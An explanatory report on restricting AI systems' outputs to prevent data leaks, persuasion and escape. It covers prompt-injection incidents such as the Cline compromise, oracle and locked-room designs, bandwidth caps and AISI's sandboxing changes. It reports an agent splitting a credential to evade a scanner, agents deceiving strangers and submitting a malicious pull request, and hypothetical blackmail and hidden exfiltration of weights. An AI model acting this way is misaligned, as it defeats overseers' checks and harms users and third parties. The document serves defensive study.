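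An agent that itself wanted to leak data would need only two of Willison's three ingredients: access to private data and a way to send it out. The third, untrusted content, matters because it can carry an attacker's instructions, which such an agent doesn't need. Keeping untrusted content away from an agent is therefore a good defence against hijacking, but it doesn't stop an agent that has its own reason to leak. An agent with a destructive tool, such as one that deletes folders, may be able to cause harm without private data or a way to send it.

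Some evidence comes from agents that nobody had hijacked. OpenAI describes an internal model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A scanner blocked its first attempt after detecting a login credential. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them when its program ran, so the scanner never encountered the whole credential. It wrote in its reasoning that it did this to evade the scanner. The case is evidence that an agent may deliberately defeat a content check, but not that it would choose to leak secrets, because the model was trying to finish its task rather than give the credential to an outsider. AISI's agents, which used authorised internet access to deceive strangers, are stronger evidence of unprompted misuse.

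Agents can also leak data by accident. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* that a coding assistant could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it collected the computer's stored settings and exposed live passwords. Apparently, no outside attacker was involved.

The lack of known thefts is only mildly reassuring, because a victim may not have records that would reveal one. In ShadowLeak, the request carrying the data came from OpenAI's servers, so it might not appear in the logs of the user's browser or employer. Microsoft runs Copilot, so it could at least look for misuse of EchoLeak.

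### Code that runs later and elsewhere

A program usually has the permissions of whoever runs it. Hardy mentioned this as the companion to his own problem, and it is what a Trojan horse exploits. Suppose an agent in a sealed sandbox writes a script and an engineer pastes it into a command window on their laptop. The script can now read the engineer's files and use their passwords, because it is running outside the sandbox.

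Code usually crosses the boundary when somebody merges it into a project, installs it as a package or pastes it. A merge normally involves a reviewer, but people often install packages without reading them. Automated systems may install them with no person involved, as happened with Mythos 5's malicious package.

A hijacked AI agent at Cline, an open-source AI coding tool, led to unwanted software being installed on users' computers. *Clinejection*, by adnanthekhan, reports that the project's maintainers added the agent on 21 December 2025 to sort incoming problem reports, and gave it broad privileges. Until 9 February 2026, anyone with a GitHub account could have planted instructions in a report and used the agent as a first step towards publishing malware to Cline's users.

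On 17 February, somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says that an unknown actor had reportedly obtained the publishing credentials by combining prompt injection with a weakness in the project's automated build system. The attack therefore relied on more than the agent's permitted actions. Fixing the vulnerability on 9 February did not prevent the release, because one credential still worked eight days later.

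The consequences were mild. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account, says the only change was an added command that installed a second program, OpenClaw, on the user's machine. *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (GitLab, 2026), a public security advisory, confirms that the rest of the package was identical to the previous version. OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source project, and Cline withdrew the release the same day. But the same command could have installed something harmful, and, as with XZ Utils, the release would have passed a check that it came from an authorised account.

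### How much can reviewers catch?

A reviewer is usually the main safeguard for code that people merge. In the AISI case, the maintainer refused the agent's malicious pull request, but one refusal that followed a student's warning doesn't show how often reviewers stop malicious code.

An operator would need to know the catch rate, the share of faulty changes that reviewers stop. Yu and colleagues found rising approval rates for agents' pull requests, but an operator can't work out the catch rate from these because nobody knows how many of the approved changes were faulty. Researchers could measure it by planting known faults in otherwise normal changes and counting how many the reviewers find. They would also need to include sound changes to measure how often reviewers wrongly reject them.

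Even then, the result would depend on the kind of fault. An accidental mistake often makes a program fail a test or behave oddly, but an agent that wanted to hide a flaw could run the tests and revise the code until it passed. A catch rate based on accidental mistakes would therefore probably overstate how often deliberate flaws are caught.

An attacker can also spread a deliberate flaw over several contributions that each look harmless, as in the XZ Utils attack. A reviewer who checks one pull request at a time will struggle to notice such a flaw. OpenAI describes a similar problem with its long-running model, whose steps could each look acceptable while the sequence led to something nobody would have approved.

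### An agent that can only open pull requests

Suppose a software firm's agent can affect the outside world only by opening pull requests on the firm's public project. An employee must approve every change before it takes effect, and the agent's sandbox has no flaws. To do its job, the agent reads a private list of problems that customers have reported. Its output can still cause a breach at three different times.

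The first is when the agent opens the request. The description becomes public immediately, so if the agent explains a bug by copying a customer's report that contains an access key, the key is exposed before anyone reviews the request. Closing the request doesn't undo the disclosure, as OpenAI found with the NanoGPT contest. Customers can also write instructions in their reports, so the agent has all three of Willison's ingredients. He describes a real GitHub tool with the same combination, which could read public reports and private code and then reveal the private material in pull requests.

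The next opportunity comes during testing. Many projects automatically test each new pull request by running the proposed code on a machine outside the agent's sandbox. If the firm's test machine holds the credentials for publishing releases, the agent's code could read them before anyone has approved it. The test machine would then be a confused deputy, because it would give the agent's code access to publishing authority that the agent itself lacks.

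Finally, a reviewer may merge a harmful change. The agent might fix a real bug in the program's report export and, in the same change, make the program send a copy of each failed export to an outside address. Once the firm releases the new version, this code runs on customers' servers with the customers' permissions.

Suppose the agent opens 40 pull requests a week and one in 500 is harmful. Over a year, that makes about four harmful requests out of 2,080. The table shows how many would get through with different kinds of review.

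| Review of each pull request | Harmful changes merged per year, on average | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer who stops 50% of harmful changes | 2.1 | 88% |
| One reviewer who stops 80% | 0.8 | 56% |
| Two independent reviewers who each stop 80% | 0.2 | 15% |

These rates are invented, and the last row is the easiest to get wrong in practice. The second review adds much less than the table shows if the second reviewer checks less carefully because the first has already approved the change, or if both rely on the agent's explanation of it.

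More reviewers would also not help if a key had already leaked in the pull request description or the code had already run during testing. The firm could avoid most of that risk without judging any code, by keeping pull requests private until an employee has read them and removing credentials from the test machine. It would still need a reviewer who could recognise the harmful line in the export code.

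## How far can outputs be restricted before the system is useless?

Operators can restrict an AI's output severely and still get useful work from it if the question has only a few possible answers or if they can check the answer. Much of what people now want from AI, such as a report on a subject they don't know, meets neither condition. Looser limits, such as a cap on the volume of output, leave the system more useful but do little against persuasion or the theft of short secrets.

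### Fixed answers

An AI that has to pick one of *k* answers conveys at most log₂ *k* bits each time. The table shows how many times it would have to answer to leak a 128-bit encryption key.

| Answer format | Bits per answer, at most | Answers needed to leak the key |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 128 |
| Yes, no or undetermined | 1.6 | 81 |
| One of 32 options | 5 | 26 |
| A probability given to three figures | 10 | 13 |

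These limits assume that the software releases every answer at a fixed time. If the AI could choose which of 64 seconds to reply in, it could add six bits to each answer. Operators can also limit the number of questions. After 20 yes-or-no answers, an outsider would still have to guess the other 108 bits of the key, which is infeasible.

An AI that can say only yes or no can't explain, plead or invent a deadline. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* predicts that a social engineering attack would take considerably longer if the AI could answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". Richer answers are riskier, but operators need fewer follow-up questions. The paper also warns that an AI could still steer people through the content of its answers. If the laboratory with the water pumps asks whether it is safe to restart one, a false "yes" could burst a main, even though the answer is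 only a single bit.

The number of answers the operator would accept limits how much an AI can hide in its output, so a long answer isn't necessarily riskier than a short one. Suppose the operator asks for the two prime factors of a 600-digit number, smaller one first. The answer runs to hundreds of digits, but only one answer is correct, and a program can check it by multiplying. The AI can refuse to answer or get it wrong, but it can't hide a password in a correct reply. Few practical questions have a single correct answer that is so easy to check. A request for a repair plan has thousands of acceptable answers, and no simple calculation can verify them.

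*The AGI Containment Problem* accepts that limiting an AI to answering a few multiple-choice questions would stop it from talking its way out, but says this would severely hamper its usefulness and make it harder to study. The operators also have to write every possible answer, much as the customer writes the bill under Lampson's masking, and the AI can only choose among them. It can pick the best of 32 repairs, for example, but can't suggest one that no engineer has considered.

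### Oracles

An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analysed ways of controlling an oracle and found considerable difficulties even with such a narrow system.

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion paper, still considers oracles "strictly safer" than AIs that act for themselves. People with opposed politics or religions would each want an autonomous AI to have their own values, but they could all agree that a safe oracle stays confined and answers accurately. This should make a safe oracle much easier to specify. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky raised a difficulty by asking whether an oracle would care about the consequences of its answers as its users do, and so warn them of a danger. An engineer who asks for the fastest way to clear a blocked pipe might get an accurate answer that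 doesn't mention that the method will flood the street. To know which side effects to mention, an oracle needs to understand something of what people value, so the two kinds of AI may not differ as much as the paper's argument suggests.

The companion paper also proposes checking answers at random. Operators would ask only questions that they could solve themselves given enough time, and would choose which answers to check after the oracle had given them. If 1,000 checked answers are all correct, the rule of three puts the error rate below about 0.3%. That is reassuring about ordinary mistakes, but an oracle that lies once in 10,000 answers would still have about a 90% chance of passing a check of 1,000. Because people could have answered the questions themselves, the oracle's main benefit would be speed.

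In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) tried to remove the oracle's reason to manipulate anyone. They assumed a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one message would get it released, and release would bring it the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle would send that message, but they proposed two designs that they argue would be safe even in this case.

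The low-bandwidth oracle chooses from a list of answers that the operators believe can't lead to its release. They can draw up the list by estimating the shortest message that could do harm and allowing only shorter ones. In one example, the oracle names the company whose shares will do best over the next week. It receives a reward of 1 if it picks the best performer on the list, 0 if it picks the worst, and something in between for the rest. Its reward must depend on that answer alone, because if it also stood to gain from later answers, it might spread a dangerous message across several that looked harmless.

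Combining several oracles creates the same problem. Suppose the operators trust messages of up to five bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits to answer. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before running the second oracle. If they can only judge the two halves together, each oracle can contribute half of a dangerous message, and both benefit when it works.

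The weak point is the estimate of how short a dangerous message can be. Armstrong and O'Rourke offer no way to calculate this length, which must depend on the reader. Publishing an answer can also make it true, since investors may buy shares in the company the oracle names. Operators therefore need questions where publishing the answer doesn't change which answer is best. Some vaguer questions still meet this condition. For example, to find out which research project is most promising, operators could fund the oracle's choice along with one picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did.

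The counterfactual oracle can give answers of any length. It works as follows:

1. The operators ask about something they can measure later, such as how much water a city will use next month.
2. The oracle answers without knowing whether anybody will read what it writes.
3. Usually, the software shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then shows people the answer.
4. Occasionally, at random, the software hides the answer from everybody for good. An automated system waits for the real figure and rewards the oracle for how close it came. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure.

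They write the reward as

*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

where *I* is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, *F* is the real figure, *o* is the oracle's answer and *S* is a scoring rule that rewards honest estimates. One such rule is −(*F* − *o*)², which penalises the square of the error. If the oracle thinks that water use will be either 40 or 60 units, with equal probability, answering 50 gives an expected penalty of 100 and answering 60 gives 200. The oracle does best by giving its true average. A plea for release would gain it nothing, because people would read the plea only in cases where the reward was already fixed at zero.

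This gives the oracle a reason to be honest without limiting what it can write, but the guarantee depends on the automated scorer being impossible to manipulate. It also restricts the questions. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment whenever the answer is erased. If an answer is erased, operators also mustn't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might foresee this and predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

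The oracle always predicts a world in which nobody saw its prediction. That is what people want from a warning, because they can then prevent the disaster it describes. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point and proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world the system uses for planning, so that users don't lose any real answers.

For other questions, the prediction can be systematically wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 when people saw the oracle's prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero for erased answers but not for published ones. The experiment illustrates how the design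 can make published predictions inaccurate, but it doesn't test the design's safety, because a network this simple could not have manipulated anybody.

The oracle also learns slowly, because it gets feedback only when an answer is erased. If one answer in 100 were erased and the oracle needed 1,000 scored answers to become reliable, operators would have to ask it roughly 100,000 questions.

### Locking the operator in

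Restricting the operator's movements is another way to make persuasion pointless. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) propose putting the AI's computer in a sealed room with one door and a human operator inside. The AI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. The AI acts only to maximize its reward in the current episode. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the AI gets zero reward for every remaining step.

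In such a room, the model at the water-pump laboratory would have had no incentive to request a network cable, because the episode would have ended before the operator could go out and connect it, and the model would have lost any remaining reward. The AI can still write ordinary text up to a set length, so it is much more useful than one that can only answer yes or no.

Cohen and colleagues proved that an AI of this kind would probably end up with no interest in gaining power outside the room. The proof assumes that no information leaves the room while the door is shut, that nobody has tampered with the computer, and that the true account of how the world works is among those the AI considers. The last assumption makes the algorithm impossible to run in practice, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives.

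The hardest assumption concerns what the AI believes. It might suspect that its real reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, and that it could raise this number by tricking the operator into having the memory altered after leaving. To discourage this belief, the design penalises any model of the world that needs a lot of memory during an episode. Cohen and colleagues assume that an accurate model in which the AI's actions affect its reward through the outside world always needs more memory than the true one. As a first test of the general idea, they examined the better-scoring programs on a public leaderboard for reinforcement learning, the training of software through rewards. Those programs used more memory in larger environments, which is consistent with the assumption but far from confirming it.

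Even with all these assumptions, the guarantee applies only after some unknown number of episodes. For the earlier episodes, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the AI would learn that an open door ends its rewards well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. The proof also covers only their algorithm, so it can't simply be applied to today's language models.

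The design doesn't make the AI honest, because the AI is rewarded for convincing the operator, and a correct answer helps only if the operator can recognise it. Cohen and colleagues think people could fix this by trial and error. A team that discovers a faulty solution would return knowing more about the problem, and could ask the AI for the best argument against its next proposal. That is reasonable for a research plan that people can study before using it. But an operator who leaves with a faulty repair and carries it out immediately could flood a street, even if the AI was only trying to maximise its reward.

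They are more concerned that the AI might blackmail the operator by threatening to cause damage outside unless it gets a high reward. They reply that the AI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, so the operator can defeat the threat by doing nothing. This is true, but an operator who does nothing also gives up any useful answer the AI provided.

Even if the theory works, the design greatly limits what the AI can do in practice. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later paper on the same design, keeps the locked room but lets an automated system give the rewards for simple tasks. An AI in that room can't use live data or send an email, so the design suits a research adviser far better than a coding agent.

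### Capping the volume

A cap on output volume interferes much less with ordinary use. If a system can send out only one megabyte a day, copying 500 gigabytes of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, would take about 1,370 years. A megabyte of text is roughly the length of a long novel, so one engineer working with the system might never notice the limit. But the cap doesn't stop the system from sending a password or a persuasive argument, because both can be short.

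Anthropic uses a cap of this kind. Crouse's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (2025) reports that the company announced new security measures alongside its Claude Opus 4 model on 22 May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the secure environments that hold its model weights. They are among more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated thieves who don't work for a state. In its accompanying report, Anthropic expected that its first implementation of the new standard would almost certainly be imperfect.

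A cap makes sense here because the weights are so large that they are slow to steal. But it has to apply to the combined output of all the machines. A thief who could send a megabyte a day from each of 1,000 machines would have the weights in 500 days.

A busy public service can't have a low cap on its total output. In an invented example, a chatbot with 500 gigabytes of weights gives ten million answers a day of two kilobytes each. It sends out 20 gigabytes a day, which matches the size of its weights in 25 days. The model couldn't paste its weights into its answers, because customers would notice. If it hid four bits in each of 20 sentences per answer, it would leak 100 megabytes a day and need nearly 14 years to leak all the weights, and its accomplice would have to collect every answer. For such a service, checking that the output is ordinary text would protect the weights more than capping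 its volume.

### Destinations, monitoring and second approvals

After its agents attacked strangers in July 2026, AISI decided to restrict what they could connect to. It already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations and is now adding them to its cyber ranges. Staff will have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

Such controls could have prevented most of what happened in July without taking away the agents' tools. A rule that let agents download files but not log in or post anything would have blocked the invented accounts, the malicious pull request and the notes to other agents. An agent could still have leaked data by encoding it in the addresses it requested. The rule would also have made the test less realistic, because an agent that can't post can't show how well it would attack through public websites. AISI says it wants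 to preserve this realism while limiting the risk.

AISI is also introducing monitoring that can flag or block an action while a test is running. Blocking is more useful than flagging when a message does harm as soon as it is sent, but false alarms then interrupt the work. AISI's runs averaged about 1,745 messages each, so a monitor that wrongly stopped 1% of them would have interrupted each run about 17 times. Operators could reduce interruptions by monitoring only messages that leave the sandbox, but they would then miss earlier signs of a plan.

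AISI's third lesson is that evaluators should assume a capable model may try to go beyond its task, and should limit in advance how far it could get. In its sandboxing guidelines, AISI recommends fitting the sandbox to each evaluation. It is also adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route, which do not restrict the agent. It advises organisations that might receive an agent's messages or code to take ordinary security measures and be cautious with outside contributions, and refers them to guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

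Requiring a second person's approval is practical for rare decisions. Anthropic requires two people to authorise access to its model weights, and a laboratory could do the same before anyone connects a sealed machine. It is much less practical for routine output. If an agent makes 200 requests a day and two people each spend a minute on every request, that takes almost seven hours of work. They would probably soon approve requests without reading them, as many programmers already do. Code review has the same weakness. A second AI that warns the operator takes less of people's time, but it also leads them to refuse honest requests.

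### Can restricted output be both safe and useful?

Some writers think no restriction would hold a sufficiently capable AI for ever. Babcock and colleagues quote the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who called confinement "intrinsically impractical" in the long run, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who thought intelligence "inherently impossible to control". Yampolskiy has argued that people can't fully control an AI far more capable than themselves.

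An answer is useful because people act on it, and someone who acts on advice they can't check is letting the AI make part of the decision. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* mentions the further danger that a society could come to depend on an AI so heavily that nobody dares to switch it off. This could happen even if the AI gave only correct answers.

*The AGI Containment Problem* argues for matching the restrictions to the AI. It calls a measure light if it is about as much trouble for developers as using a software library, medium if it noticeably slows them down, and heavy if it severely reduces what the system can do. It judged light measures sufficient for research in 2016. It also argues that above some level of intelligence, people should not hold two-way conversations with an AI they don't trust, and that above a still higher level they should treat even its log files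 with great care.

One argument for this approach is that people won't tolerate heavy measures they consider unnecessary. According to the paper, earlier proposals were too burdensome for competitive projects to adopt. Babcock and colleagues add that if a container is too awkward, researchers may break something essential to its security to get their work done. A moderate restriction that people keep in place can therefore be safer than a severe one they bypass.

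Yampolskiy co-wrote both papers, and their positions differ less than they seem to. The second also describes containment as "not a long-term solution", and treats it as a way to test an AI while developers work on making it trustworthy enough to need no container. A laboratory that only wants to test whether a model is safe can accept restrictions that would ruin a commercial product. The papers mainly disagree about how capable an AI can become before even testing it is too dangerous, and nobody can settle that with current systems.

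To match restrictions to capability, operators also need to know how capable the AI is. *The AGI Containment Problem* acknowledges that testing whether an AI is safe to test may itself be unsafe. Operators could start with the strictest format and relax it gradually, but tests under strict rules reveal little about what will happen under looser ones. For example, an AI's yes-or-no answers don't show how persuasive it would be in conversation.

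The restrictions also need review whenever the models improve. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and admits it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable.
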